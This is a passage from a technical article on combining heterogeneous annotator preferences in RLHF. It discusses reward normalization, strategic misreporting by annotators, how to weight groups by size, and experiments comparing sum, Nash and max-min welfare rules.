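*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) uses a broader scale. It keeps a running record of each preference group's rewards and compares the reward for every new answer with that group's past rewards. It does this because some groups, such as users who want highly technical answers, are harder to satisfy and consistently produce lower rewards. The scale therefore depends on the model's past answers and can drift during training. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord avoid a similar drift by fixing the probabilities of the options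 in advance. Otherwise, a decision-maker might make a choice knowing they would later regret it.

A scale that covers many prompts must also avoid comparing rewards across prompts. Each prompt's rewards include a constant that comparisons between answers to the same prompt cannot determine, and these constants affect the variance over all pairs of prompts and answers. The developer should instead compute the variance within each prompt and average these variances.

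The mix of prompts then affects how much each type counts. Suppose one type cares only about religious questions, which make up 1% of prompts, and its reward gaps on them are the same size as other types' gaps on every prompt. Normalizing the range of its policy values makes each of those gaps count 100 times as much as anyone else's, while variance normalization makes it count 10 times as much. Some extra weight seems reasonable, because the type has no influence on the other 99% of prompts. But if the developer doubles the share of religious questions in the training set, the factors fall to 50 and about 7, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

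### Asking people how much they care

Richer feedback might replace these conventions with evidence. Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators how much they would pay to replace one answer with another. They object to using ratings because a 5 out of 5 doesn't mean five times as good as a 1. Two people may also use the same scale differently. Five annotators made more than 25,000 of these payment judgements, and estimated that each took 6% to 10% longer than an ordinary comparison. One annotator would pay a lot to replace a spreadsheet error message with a real answer about data structures. In another case, a slightly more formal explanation of "nuclear family" was worth almost nothing.

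The prices contained information that the choices did not. Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on the prices and another on plain choices, then tested both on new pairs. The model trained on prices predicted what people would pay with 56% lower squared error. The prices are therefore good evidence about which improvements matter most to the people who judged them.

Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's prices by that annotator's standard deviation. The comparison between people therefore comes from variance normalization, and doesn't show that one person cares more than another. Without this step, richer people might count for more because a dollar means less to them. Their theorem about finding the best model concerns a single developer's preferences, and they state that they aren't trying to combine different people's preferences.

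Response times can help show whether someone chooses consistently because they have a strong preference or because they decide cautiously. In the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of how people decide, evidence for one option builds up at a rate v, mixed with noise, until it reaches a threshold a. With noise of a standard size, the log-odds of the choice are 2av and the average decision time is (a/v)·tanh(av). Someone with v = 1 and a = 1 chooses the better answer 88% of the time. Someone with a weaker preference (v = 0.5) and more caution (a = 2) does too, but takes four times as long on average. Response times still measure preference only relative to each person's own mental noise, and long answers or slow readers can distort them.

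Park and colleagues ask annotators to report probabilities. If an annotator assigns 0.8 to one answer and 0.2 to another, the implied reward gap is log 4, about 1.4, and the annotator does not have to repeat the comparison many times. Within a type, this can reveal disagreement that pooled choices hide. But to prove that combining these reports is equivalent to combining rewards, Park and colleagues assume that all annotators' rewards share a lower bound. The reports cannot confirm this assumption because, like comparisons, they do not determine the zero point of each annotator's rewards.

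Best-of-three choices add even less about scale. They don't provide a new unit, because in the usual extension of the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of choosing y over y' are e^(r(y) − r(y')) whether or not a third answer is available. As explained earlier, they do help to uncover types when the data don't record them.

Choices between lotteries would provide more information. If type 1's annotators are indifferent between B for certain and a 70% chance of A with a 30% chance of C, then B's reward lies 70% of the way from C's to A's. This proportion doesn't depend on how consistently they choose, so it would test the fitted gaps directly. Such choices would also show whether average reward is the right measure of a policy's value to them. But the distance from C to A, which sets the type's weight in the sum, would remain unknown.

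All these methods improve our knowledge of one type's preferences. Comparing types requires a further assumption, such as that a dollar, a second of thought or a percentage point means the same to both. If prices, response times and ratings all suggested that type 2 cares roughly twice as much as type 1, it would be reasonable to take that seriously, but the three measures could share a bias. A group that expresses itself forcefully might give high ratings, quote high prices and answer quickly without being any more affected.

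### When exaggeration pays

Once strength of preference counts, people have a reason to overstate it. Park and colleagues illustrate this with a minimum rule applied to probability reports. One annotator assigns 0.6 to the first of two answers and 0.4 to the second, while all the others assign 0.2 and 0.8. The rule takes the lowest probability reported for each answer, 0.2 and 0.4, and rescales them to add up to 1, which gives ⅓ and ⅔. If the lone annotator instead reports 13/15 and 2/15, the lowest figures become 0.2 and 2/15, and the result is 0.6 and 0.4, which is what that annotator wanted, however many others disagree.

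Normalization limits how strong a preference anyone can claim, but annotators can still manipulate the result by misreporting their preferences. In the running example with size weights, range normalization picks A, which is worth nothing to type 2. If type 2's annotators pretend to like B as much as C, B's score rises to 0.775, above A's 0.75. They can do this in ordinary comparisons by always choosing B over A and choosing at random between B and C. Variance normalization also picks A, and type 2 can overturn that choice by claiming that B is its favourite and that C lies halfway between B and A. According to Stuart Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, any normalization that leads to Pareto-optimal choices is vulnerable to lying and dependent on irrelevant alternatives, unless it makes one party a dictator.

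Park and colleagues propose charging annotators for their influence. The combined opinion is the one with the smallest total distance from everyone's reports, and each annotator pays the amount by which their report increases the total distance for the others. Suppose two annotators have true opinions (0.6, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.8), and the distance is a KL divergence for which the combined opinion is the rescaled geometric mean of the reports. If both report honestly, the result is about (0.38, 0.62). The first annotator's distance from it is 0.10 and their payment is 0.09, which sum to about 0.18 before rounding. By reporting (0.9, 0.1), that annotator could reduce the distance to zero, but the payment alone would be 0.38, so they do better by reporting honestly.

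Somebody has to collect the payments, and Park and colleagues suggest using taxes or adjustments to annotators' pay. The scheme also assumes that a given distance is worth the same amount of money to everyone. If one annotator would pay far more than another to move the result by the same distance, the scheme no longer guarantees honesty. The payments therefore rely on the same kind of comparison between annotators that they were meant to protect.

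Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study what is possible without payments. A method is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. The paper proves that neither MaxMin-RLHF nor the pessimistic method of Zhong and colleagues is strategyproof. Under the pessimistic method, one dishonest annotator can, in the worst case, destroy almost all of the attainable welfare by claiming to care strongly about a feature of the answers that doesn't matter to anyone, including themselves.

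With k annotators, any strategyproof method can also end up with as little as 1/k of the best attainable average welfare. The proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that such a method must either follow one fixed annotator or choose between two fixed options, and both can lead to very low welfare.

Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that a policy can adjust each feature of its answers independently. Their method estimates how much each annotator values each feature, takes the median for every feature, and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable values consistent with the data. Overstating a preference that is already above the median changes nothing. With limited data the method is only approximately strategyproof, but any gain from lying shrinks as each annotator makes more comparisons, provided the comparisons cover the possible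 policies well.

The median achieves this by ignoring strength of preference. When features are independent and the estimates are accurate, the best policy depends only on whether each median is positive or negative, so it follows the majority on every feature. Like the ranking-based rules, the method needs no common scale, but a minority that cares strongly about a feature will lose to a majority that hardly cares.

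### What evidence can settle

A developer may not need an exact exchange rate between the types' rewards. With equal weights, the sum in the running example is highest for B whenever a unit of type 2's reward is worth between 0.5 and 1.75 units of type 1's. With size weights, the range is 1.5 to 5.25. Evidence that the true figure is probably close to 1 would therefore support B with equal weights and A with size weights, even if it were too rough to distinguish 0.8 from 1.2.

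Developers can collect some of this evidence. Questions with a clearly correct answer can show whether one type's annotators are more careful. If they are, the developer can correct for the difference, assuming that both types care equally about getting such questions right. Repeated comparisons reveal hidden disagreement, and lottery choices test the size of the gaps between rewards. Refitting the reward models with different training settings shows how much of a type's scale comes from the training setup. A developer can also run the same welfare function under several normalizations and several collections of prompts. If the resulting policies are similar, the choice of scale has little practical effect in that case.

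No experiment can determine whether stronger preferences should count for more. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord list three possible aims of normalization: to describe how people's utilities really compare, to correct for those differences so that someone with extremely strong preferences doesn't dominate, or to provide a fair basis for agreement when there is no fact about how utilities compare. Measurements of intensity are relevant to the first aim. But a developer who wants every type to have equal say could accept that type 2 cares twice as much and still refuse to give it twice the weight.

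## How much should the size of a group count?

Equal weight can mean equal weight for every type or for every person. In the running example, type 1 has three times as many annotators as type 2. If both types get the same weight, each member of type 2 counts three times as much as a member of type 1. If every person gets the same weight, type 1 has three quarters of the total.

A developer can also choose a weighting in between, with each type's weight proportional to n^α, where n is the number of people in the type and α is between 0 and 1. Setting α = 1 gives size weighting, α = 0 gives equal weighting, and α = ½ makes a type's weight proportional to the square root of its size. Max-min ignores size. The table applies these options to the example, with almost no KL penalty.

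| Weighting | Type 1's weight | Choice | Weight of a type 2 member relative to a type 1 member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, size weights | 75% | A | 1 |
| Sum, square-root weights | 63% | B | 1.7 |
| Sum, equal weights | 50% | B | 3 |
| Max-min | 36% (implied) | 91% B, 9% C | 5.25 |

Under the sum, A beats B when type 1 has more than two thirds of the weight, which happens when α is above about 0.63. Max-min has no weights, but its choice also maximizes a sum in which type 1 has 36% of the weight, whatever the sizes of the types. If type 2 had only 1% of the annotators, each of its members would count 173 times as much as a member of type 1 under max-min, 99 times as much under equal weights and about 10 times as much under square-root weights.

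### People, minorities and stakeholders

The argument for size weighting is that a person's interests don't matter less just because many other people share them. If one annotator in a hundred is type 2, choosing B over A lowers the reward of 99 people by 0.6 each and raises one person's by 1.2. The proportional veto core and the method of Kim and colleagues apply the same idea by tying a group's influence to its size.

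Defenders of equal weights worry about groups that lose every time because they are small. They can also argue that some types are stakeholders whose weight shouldn't depend on their numbers. A hospital that trains an assistant on feedback from patients, nurses and pharmacists might want to weight the three groups equally, even if it employs ten nurses for every pharmacist. Zhong and colleagues give all parties the same weight for a similar reason. They define a party as a persistent source of preferences, which can be one individual or a stakeholder group that several annotators represent.

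But equal weights protect a small type only when few other types oppose it. If three types had type 1's rewards, A would have the highest equally weighted sum, and type 2 would get nothing.

Political institutions often compromise between counting people equally and counting groups equally. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020) describes degressive proportionality, which gives smaller groups more than a proportional share of seats. In one of its examples, a standard proportional method gives five groups 7, 2, 1, 0 and 0 seats, while a degressive rule gives them 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The European Parliament uses a degressive system. *Bargaining among Groups* (Chae and Moulin, 2004) derives a family of bargaining solutions from a consistency axiom and some invariance and monotonicity conditions. In each, a group's bargaining power is proportional to its size raised to a fixed power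 α, but the conditions allow any α from zero upwards.

A statistical argument supports weighting groups by the square root of their size. Suppose each group sends one delegate, who votes yes or no with the group's majority, and we want the delegates' weighted vote to come as close as possible to the result of a vote by everybody. *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting* (2012) shows that, if the groups vote independently, a delegate's weight should equal the expected margin within the group. If the n people in a group vote as if by tossing coins, the expected margin is about 0.8·√n, or 8 votes for a group of 100 and 80 for a group of 10,000, so the weight should be proportional to the square root of size. If they all vote the same way, the margin is n, and the weight should be proportional to size itself. Barberà and Jackson (2006), in *On the Weights of Nations*, likewise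 found that the weights that maximize total expected utility depend on both the size of a district and how closely its people's preferences are correlated.

This argument gives little support to square-root weights for annotator types. Members of a type share a reward function, so they vote together. Even if their reward functions differed, the average of their true rewards would reflect how divided they are, whereas a delegate's yes-or-no vote doesn't show the margin. Multiplying that average by the number of members gives their total reward, whether or not they agree. A developer could still choose the square root as a compromise between weighting people equally and weighting groups equally, but that would be a value judgement.

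### Splitting a type

When every type has equal weight, the number of types can decide the outcome. If a clustering algorithm divides type 1 into two types with identical rewards, type 1's preferences get two thirds of the weight, and A and B tie. If it divides type 1 into three, A wins, although nobody's preferences have changed. If it instead divides type 2 into two, C wins, so a quarter of the annotators get their favourite answer every time. In the table, the Nash rule measures gains from each type's worst value.

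| Types found | Sum, equal weights | Sum, square-root weights | Nash, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 and type 2 | B | B | B |
| Type 1 in two parts | A and B tie | A | B |
| Type 1 in three parts | A | A | 17% A, 83% B |
| Type 2 in two parts | C | B | 83% B, 17% C |

With size weights, every row would show A under the sum, and 17% A and 83% B under the Nash rule. The sizes of the parts add up to the size of the original type, so its total weight stays the same. Max-min would also give the same result in every row, 91% B and 9% C, because adding a copy of a type doesn't change the lowest value. If weights are proportional to n^α, dividing a type into k equal parts multiplies its total weight by k^(1 − α), so only α = 1 keeps the total unchanged.

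*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) uses this property to justify weighting types by their probability in a Nash bargain. Splitting a type into two identical ones then leaves the agreement unchanged, as long as their probabilities add up to that of the original type. *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games* (2009) cites a 1977 result by Ehud Kalai that any weighted Nash bargain is equivalent to an unweighted one with more players. In the example, weights of 75% and 25% rank policies in the same order as the product V_1 × V_1 × V_1 × V_2, which treats type 1 as three players.

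Developers who recover types from data usually choose the number of types by how well the clusters fit. With equal weights, that number also affects how much influence each group has, even though cluster fit has nothing to do with how much it should have. Equal weights also favour groups with more internal variety. If some type 1 annotators like bullet points and others don't, the algorithm may count them as two types even though they agree about A, B and C. Zhong and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that somebody has specified the parties and their weights in advance. Equal weights are therefore easier to defend for predefined groups, such as nurses and pharmacists, than for clusters found in the data.

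Max-min is also sensitive to the number of types when the members of a type differ, as they usually do. Suppose half of type 1 values B at 1.8 and the other half at 1.0, so the average is still 1.4. If the developer treats the halves as two types, the half that likes B less can determine the minimum, and the max-min choice changes from 91% B and 9% C to 91% B and 9% A. Type 2's value falls from 1.27 to 1.09. The size-weighted sum of the true rewards doesn't change, because the average of the two halves is the reward that type 1 had before. In general, the more finely a developer divides the annotators, the lower the best attainable minimum, until the max-min choice depends on whichever individual is hardest to please.

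### Comparisons, annotators and people affected

A type can make up different shares of the comparisons, the annotators and the people whom the model affects. Suppose type 1 has 75 of the 100 annotators, but each type 2 annotator makes twice as many comparisons. Type 1 then supplies 60% of the comparisons. Suppose also that only 30% of the model's users will have type 1's preferences. The weighted sum is highest for A if the developer weights the types by annotators, for B if by comparisons and for C if by users.

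Pooling all annotators' comparisons weights each type by how many comparisons it supplies. In Chakraborty and colleagues' analysis, a group's weight in the pooled preferences is the probability that one of its members supplies the feedback on a given pair. Correcting for unequal numbers of comparisons is not enough. Zhong and colleagues simulated 24 parties in three clusters with different preferences, where half the parties supplied twice as many comparisons as the others. One pooled model counted every comparison equally and the other gave every party the same total weight, but neither could represent all three clusters' preferences in a single reward.

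A group's share of the comparisons has little moral significance, since it partly reflects who worked the longest hours. Its share of the annotators is more meaningful if the developer recruited them as a representative sample. For someone who believes in one person, one vote, the best measure is usually the group's share of the people affected, who can include people who never use the model. Measuring that share requires a survey or some other outside evidence.

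To change a pooled model's weights from one kind of size to another, the developer multiplies each comparison's contribution to the training loss by

(the type's target share) / (the type's share of the comparisons).

In the example, weighting types by their share of users instead of their share of comparisons means multiplying the weight of type 1's comparisons by 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 and type 2's by 0.7/0.4 = 1.75. A developer with a separate reward for each type can use the target shares as the weights w_u in the welfare function without reweighting the data.

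Reweighting makes the estimates noisier. With these factors, 1,000 comparisons give estimates about as precise as 730 equally weighted ones would. If a type supplied 1% of the comparisons and the developer raised its weight to 25%, the 1,000 comparisons would be equivalent to only about 150. Reweighting also assumes that a type's annotators have the same preferences as the users they represent. If type 2's annotators are all university students and its users are mostly retired, giving the students more weight may not help the retired users.

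Without type labels, a developer may not know each type's share of the population, because pooled comparisons only set limits on the shares. If everyone in the running example chose without error, the win rates would fit any population in which between 50% and 75% of people like A best.

### Mistakes in assigning annotators

A developer who infers types from people's choices will put some people in the wrong type. Suppose this happens to 20% of each type in the example. Type 1's apparent share is then 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65%, just below the two thirds needed for A to win. If the developer has accurate rewards from a carefully labelled sample but takes the sizes from this faulty classification, B gets the higher size-weighted sum instead of A. If the developer knows the error rate e and it is the same for both types, they can recover the true share as (0.65 − e)/(1 − 2e) = 75%.

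The effect is different if the developer also learns the rewards from the misclassified groups. The group labelled type 2 now consists of 43% type 1 annotators, and its average rewards are 0.86 for A, 1.29 for B and 1.14 for C. With size weights, the errors in the rewards and in the sizes cancel, and the sums are still 1.5 for A and 1.35 for B. With equal weights they don't cancel, and A now beats B by an average of 1.35 to 1.34, because many type 1 annotators help determine type 2's reward. This calculation uses true average rewards. With fitted Bradley-Terry rewards, the errors would cancel only approximately, since disagreement within a group distorts those rewards.

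Adding up each annotator's probability of belonging to a type can be more accurate than assigning each annotator to their most likely type. If each of 100 annotators has a 60% chance of belonging to type 1, assigning them all to type 1 would give it all the weight instead of 60%. Zhong and colleagues assume that the developer knows who belongs to each party. They leave open how the final policy should account for uncertain membership or for people who belong to several parties at once.

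### A test with three equal groups

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) tested how pooling preferences affects groups with conflicting tastes. The researchers simulated 60 raters, who made 971 comparisons of answers to 20 prompts. One group wanted concise answers (20 to 35 words), another wanted detailed answers (60 to 90 words), and the third wanted technical or formal answers (40 to 60 words). Members followed their group's preference 80% to 85% of the time. The researchers trained simple reward models on three quarters of the raters and tested them on the rest.

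They sorted the comparisons into three clusters without using the group labels, then fitted a separate model to each cluster to test against the pooled model. They chose three clusters after trying every number from two to six. The clusters matched the true groups only moderately, scoring 0.44 on an index where 1 is a perfect match and random assignment scores about 0. The table gives the percentage of choices that each method predicted correctly.

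| Group, as the paper labels it | Pooled model | Separate models |
|---|---|---|
| Mode 0 (minority) | 41.2 | 68.8 |
| Mode 1 (majority) | 56.2 | 63.5 |
| Mode 2 (minority) | 40.3 | 73.1 |
| All | 46.9 | 67.9 |

Each group in the study by Gopinadh and colleagues had 20 raters, so group size can't explain why the pooled model served one group better. The study therefore doesn't support their conclusion that pooling lets the majority dominate. Its strongest result is that separate models, even with imperfect clusters, did 21 percentage points better overall than the pooled model, which did worse than guessing. The gap between the best- and worst-served groups also narrowed, from 15.9 to 9.6 points, but this result is less certain because the test set had only about 80 comparisons per group. The group that pooling served best did worst with separate models. The researchers didn't train a language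 model on any of these rewards.

Chakraborty and colleagues provide better evidence about the effect of group size, because they varied the ratio between the groups and found that the minority did worse as its share fell.

### Small types and noisy rewards

Even with its own reward model, a small type is at a disadvantage because it usually supplies fewer comparisons. Mukherjee and colleagues use an error bound for separately fitted rewards that is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons. If one type supplies 99% of the data and another 1%, the smaller type's bound is about ten times as large. Their bound for the shared-feature method depends only on the total number of comparisons. This can't hold for very small types, because a type that made no comparisons could value the shared features in any proportion. In their film-review test, the minority's score still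 fell as its share of the data shrank.

The choice of weights determines how much noise in the estimated rewards matters. Suppose all comparisons are equally informative and each type supplies them in proportion to its size. The size-weighted sum has the same standard error however many types there are, because the types with the noisiest rewards have the least weight. With equal weights, the standard error is 15% larger than with size weights for two types with shares of 75% and 25%, and five times as large for shares of 99% and 1%.

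Zhong and colleagues prove guarantees for the sum, the Nash product and the minimum that all depend on the party with the fewest comparisons. If one party supplies 100 comparisons and the others 10,000 each, the guarantee is the same as if everyone had supplied 100. They also have a method that averages the parties' win rates without fitting rewards, where the uncertainty about any two answers depends on whichever party compared them least often. If one party never compared them, the method treats the average preference between them as unknown, even if every other party provided plenty of data.

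Pessimistic estimates guard against such errors, but their effect depends on the rule. Suppose uncertainty lowers type 1's estimated value by 0.1 and type 2's by 0.3, whatever the policy. The sum's choice doesn't change, because every policy loses the same amount. Under max-min's original policy, type 2 now has the lower estimate, so max-min raises C's probability from 9% to 18%. This raises type 2's true value from 1.27 to 1.35 and lowers type 1's to 1.15. The size-weighted Nash rule, with gains measured from zero, raises B's probability from 83% to 98%, and type 2's true value rises from 1.0 to almost 1.2. Like max-min, the Nash rule therefore tends to give types with poor data more influence.

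Pessimism can also hurt a small type if the uncertainty is mainly about the answers it likes. Suppose type 2's annotators have rarely seen C, and the pessimistic estimate of their reward for it is 1 instead of 2. Max-min then never chooses C, and type 2's true value falls slightly, from 1.27 to 1.2. With the 30% and 70% weights based on users, the sum switches from C to B, and type 2's value falls further, from 2 to 1.2. Collecting more of type 2's comparisons involving C would fix this under either rule.

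### Choosing whose feedback to collect

A developer with a fixed budget can decide how many comparisons to buy from each type. If all comparisons are equally noisy, the size-weighted sum is most accurate when the number from each type is proportional to its size, and the equally weighted sum is most accurate when every type supplies the same number. Because the developer fits a separate reward for each type, buying extra comparisons from a small type doesn't require giving it extra weight. In a pooled model, the extra comparisons would automatically increase that type's weight.

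Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, apply a welfare function to this decision. Their method, welfare-aware preference acquisition, assumes that a language model has already guessed how each person would judge each pair of answers, and that the developer can replace some of the guesses with human labels. Each person's utility U_i is 1 minus the average squared error of the labels used for them, where a human label counts as having no error. The method chooses the labels that maximize

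Σ_i w_i · (U_i + ε)^ρ / ρ,

with the logarithm in place of the power when ρ = 0. The weights w_i can favour a chosen group, and a lower ρ gives priority to people whose preferences the guesses predict badly. The small constant ε keeps the expression finite.

The value of buying one more label for person i is roughly proportional to

(expected reduction in error) × w_i × (U_i + ε)^(ρ − 1).

With ρ = −5 and ε = 0.5, the same reduction in error is worth about 1.8 times as much for someone with a utility of 0.77 as for someone at 0.90. The developer can't know the errors before buying the labels, so the method estimates them by comparing the first model's guesses with those of several other models. It then buys the most valuable label, updates that person's utility and repeats. Ding and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the best set of labels for the estimated objective. It works because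 each label helps only one person and each further label for that person is worth less.

The main experiments used four collections of simulated people with synthetic preferences, and simulated human labeling by revealing answers already in the dataset. With a budget covering 20% of the comparisons and no special priorities, average utility on the African collection was 90.4%, compared with 85.5% when labels were bought at random. For the worst-served tenth of people, it was 87.5%, compared with 81.8%.

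The researchers also picked a random tenth of the people as a priority group. With ρ = 1, doubling that group's weights raised its utility by 9 to 10 points across the four collections, but used more than a third of the budget and lowered utility for the worst-served. Keeping the doubled weights but lowering ρ to −5 reduced the priority group's gain to about 4 points and undid much of the harm. Without a priority group, lowering ρ helped the worst-served by less than 0.3 points.

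This use of a welfare function avoids part of the problem of comparing rewards, because prediction error has the same zero and unit for everyone. But predicting two people's preferences equally well doesn't mean satisfying them equally well. The trained model also receives a profile of the person it is answering, so it can give different answers to people who disagree.

Ding and colleagues then trained language models on the resulting labels. With the priority group's weights doubled and ρ = −5, buying 20% of the labels gave 75% to 86% of the average improvement in predicting preferences that a full set of true labels would have given. The welfare settings had little effect at this stage. On the two collections where the researchers compared four settings, the average utility, the utility of the worst-served and the utility of the priority group each varied by at most 0.13 points among people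 seen in training. Choosing labels with the method instead of at random made a difference of at least 0.37 points.

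## Whether the choice of rule changes the result, and what people prefer

In Ding and colleagues' experiments, changing the welfare function had little effect on the trained models. We should expect this when a single policy suits every type well, and much of the published evidence comes from such cases. When types disagree strongly and no answer is a good compromise, different welfare functions produce very different models.

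### When the rules agree

If one policy is best for every type, it is among the best choices under the sum, the Nash product and max-min. A weaker version holds when a policy is nearly best for every type. If each type's value is scaled from 0 (its worst) to 1 (its best) and some policy gives every type at least 1 − ε, then max-min also gives every type at least 1 − ε. Under the size-weighted sum, the weighted shortfalls total at most ε, so a type with share w gets at least 1 − ε/w. The size-weighted Nash rule guarantees that type at least (1 − ε)^(1/w), which is almost the same when ε is small compared with w.

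Near-agreement protects large types much better than small ones. With ε = 0.02, a type with a quarter of the annotators gets at least 0.92 whichever rule the developer uses, but a type with 1% of the annotators is guaranteed only 0.13 under the Nash rule and could get nothing under the sum.

A strong KL penalty also makes the rules produce similar policies, because it keeps every policy close to the same reference. In the running example with β = 1, equal weights and a uniform reference policy, the sum rule produces A 30% of the time, B 40% and C 30%. The Nash rule and max-min change these probabilities by at most about two percentage points, which few users would notice.

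### When they part

Without the compromise answer B and the KL penalty, and with type 1 at 75% of the annotators, the size-weighted sum always gives A, the size-weighted Nash rule gives A three quarters of the time, and max-min gives A half the time. Type 2's value is 0 under the sum, 0.5 under the Nash rule and 1 under max-min. If the types were equal in size, the Nash rule and max-min would both give an even mix, and the sum would be the same for every mix.

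In an example from Halpern and colleagues, a compromise answer is worth 2 to every annotator, while another answer is worth 3 to half of them and 1 to the rest. The two answers have equal sums, but the compromise has the higher Nash product, 4 against 3. If even slightly more than half of the annotators prefer the second answer, it has the higher sum. A developer who has to pick one answer using the size-weighted Nash rule would switch to the second when 63% of annotators prefer it, and one using max-min would never switch.

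Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, simulated agents with preferences over short sequences of tokens and varied the strength of conflict by changing how strongly each agent favoured its preferred tokens. They tested whether any coalition could do better by taking its proportional share of the probability and assigning it as it liked. As preferences became more polarized, coalitions could improve on the utilitarian policy by larger amounts, but they could never improve on the Nash policy.

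The running example shows why. If type 2 controlled a quarter of the probability, it could have C chosen a quarter of the time, which is worth 0.5 to it. That is more than the 0 it gets from "always A" but less than the 1.0 it gets from the size-weighted Nash policy.

### How often this happens in existing data

*Intuitions of Compromise* found that the sum and the Nash product pick different options in fewer than 2% of cases in each of three existing datasets. They differed in 1,521 of 98,694 cases in Value Kaleidoscope, a collection of moral dilemmas with the values for and against each action. The counts were 3 of 291 in NLPositionality and 89 of 12,600 in the driverless-car dilemmas of Moral Machines. For randomly drawn outcomes with three groups and three proposals, the rate was 17%, so how often the rules differ depends heavily on how the outcomes are distributed.

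Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, found more disagreement in 1,535 simulated dilemmas between two AI agents. The sum, the minimum and the Nash product gave the same best outcomes in 90% of them. All the exceptions were versions of Chicken, a game in which each side wants the other to back down. In these games, mutual cooperation often ties under the sum with an outcome where only one side backs down, but it is the only best outcome under the other two rules. The games are symmetric and have only two players, so they don't cover unequal group sizes, one of the main reasons the rules give different results.

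### Choosing statements for a group

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, tested the rules on people. Small groups in the United Kingdom wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A fine-tuned version of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, used the opinions to draft 16 statements that the group might accept. A reward model then predicted how much each participant would agree with each draft, given that participant's opinion. A welfare function combined these predictions to select one draft, in effect treating each participant as a separate type.

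Participants preferred the utilitarian version's statements to those of Chinchilla without fine-tuning more than 70% of the time, and the least satisfied members of the groups also tended to agree with them more. On 41% of the questions that had divided a group, this version produced a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with.

In a separate experiment, the researchers selected drafts under the utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian rules, asked participants to rate them, and calculated all three kinds of welfare from the ratings. No rule's drafts scored highest on that rule's own measure, though they should have. The confidence interval excluded chance in only one of the nine comparisons, and there the utilitarian drafts had higher egalitarian welfare than the egalitarian drafts, the opposite of what the rules should produce. One such result in nine could easily be luck. Bakker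 and colleagues concluded that they could not show that different welfare functions lead to different behaviour.

They suggest that the utilitarian drafts already raised agreement among dissenters, so the rules tended to favour similar drafts. Some correlation between a small group's average and minimum reward is unavoidable. If five people's rewards vary independently and follow a normal distribution, the correlation across drafts is 0.67. It rises to 0.91 if half of the variation is shared, perhaps because everyone prefers a clearly written statement.

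The drafts also differed little, since all 16 came from one model trained to write consensus statements. Choosing the best draft under the utilitarian rule was only modestly better than taking one at random. Bakker and colleagues compare this gain to the advantage of their 70-billion-parameter system over a 1.4-billion-parameter version, against which it had a win rate of 59%. The difference between two rules for choosing the best draft is likely to be even smaller.

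A wider search can make a rule more effective. Blair and Larson measured how badly a statement fits its least satisfied participant by its perplexity to a model prompted with that participant's opinion. Lower perplexity means the model gives the statement a higher probability, which they treat as a better fit. The best of four finished drafts averaged 6.35. Beam search, which builds several statements token by token and keeps the most promising, reached 2.87. But they used the same measure to guide the search and to score the results, and they didn't ask people to rate the statements.

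Noisy predictions could explain why the egalitarian rule did worse on its own measure, since errors distort a minimum more than an average. Suppose half of the variation in true rewards is shared, and each prediction has an independent error with the same variance as the true reward. The average prediction then has a correlation of 0.79 with the group's true minimum, compared with at most 0.73 for the lowest prediction. In this case, a developer who wanted to help the least satisfied person would do better to maximize the average.

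The lack of a common zero point for people's scores may have made things worse. Bakker and colleagues trained the reward model on pairs of statements rated by the same person, and assumed for simplicity that its scores were comparable between people. If one participant's scores were all too low, the egalitarian rule would have ranked statements by that participant's scores alone.

When the researchers left some participants' opinions out of the model's prompt, those participants agreed with the resulting statements less than the others did, by about half a point on the seven-point scale. In this system, the choice of whom to include had a clearer effect than the weighting rule.

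### Training one model under several rules

More recent experiments apply the rules during training. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) trained Gemma 2B, a small open model, to predict how people in different countries answer survey questions. Each country was a group, and its reward measured how closely the model's prediction matched that country's answers. The researchers trained separate versions on the average, minimum and maximum of these rewards.

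In one test, the model ranked the possible answers by popularity and earned more for placing the popular ones correctly. Training on the average gave an average score of 0.58 and a score of 0.47 for the worst-served country. Training on the minimum gave 0.53 and 0.44, so it lowered even the worst-served country's score, which it was meant to protect. The researchers acknowledge that this dataset may make agreement between groups relatively easy.

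*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) extended the comparison to three models. The table shows the results for countries, with the average score first and the worst-served country's score second. In the "shares" task, each model predicted what share of people would choose each answer.

| Task and model | Trained on average | Trained on minimum | Adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares, Gemma 2 2B | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
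| Shares, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.826 / 0.802 | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.848 / 0.834 |
| Shares, Qwen3 0.6B | 0.726 / 0.706 | 0.810 / 0.786 | 0.824 / 0.809 |
| Ranking, Gemma 2 2B | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| Ranking, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| Ranking, Qwen3 0.6B | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |

The average and the minimum gave almost identical results on the shares task for Gemma and Llama. The large gap for Qwen is weak evidence about the rules, because training on the average left Qwen slightly below its starting score of 0.730. On the ranking task, training on the minimum helped the worst-served country in all three models, but lowered Llama's average score by 0.075. This may be because predicted shares can lie between two countries' answers, while a ranking often has to be closer to one of them. Training on the minimum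 also raised the worst-served group's ranking score by 0.003 to 0.027 when American demographic groups were used instead of countries.

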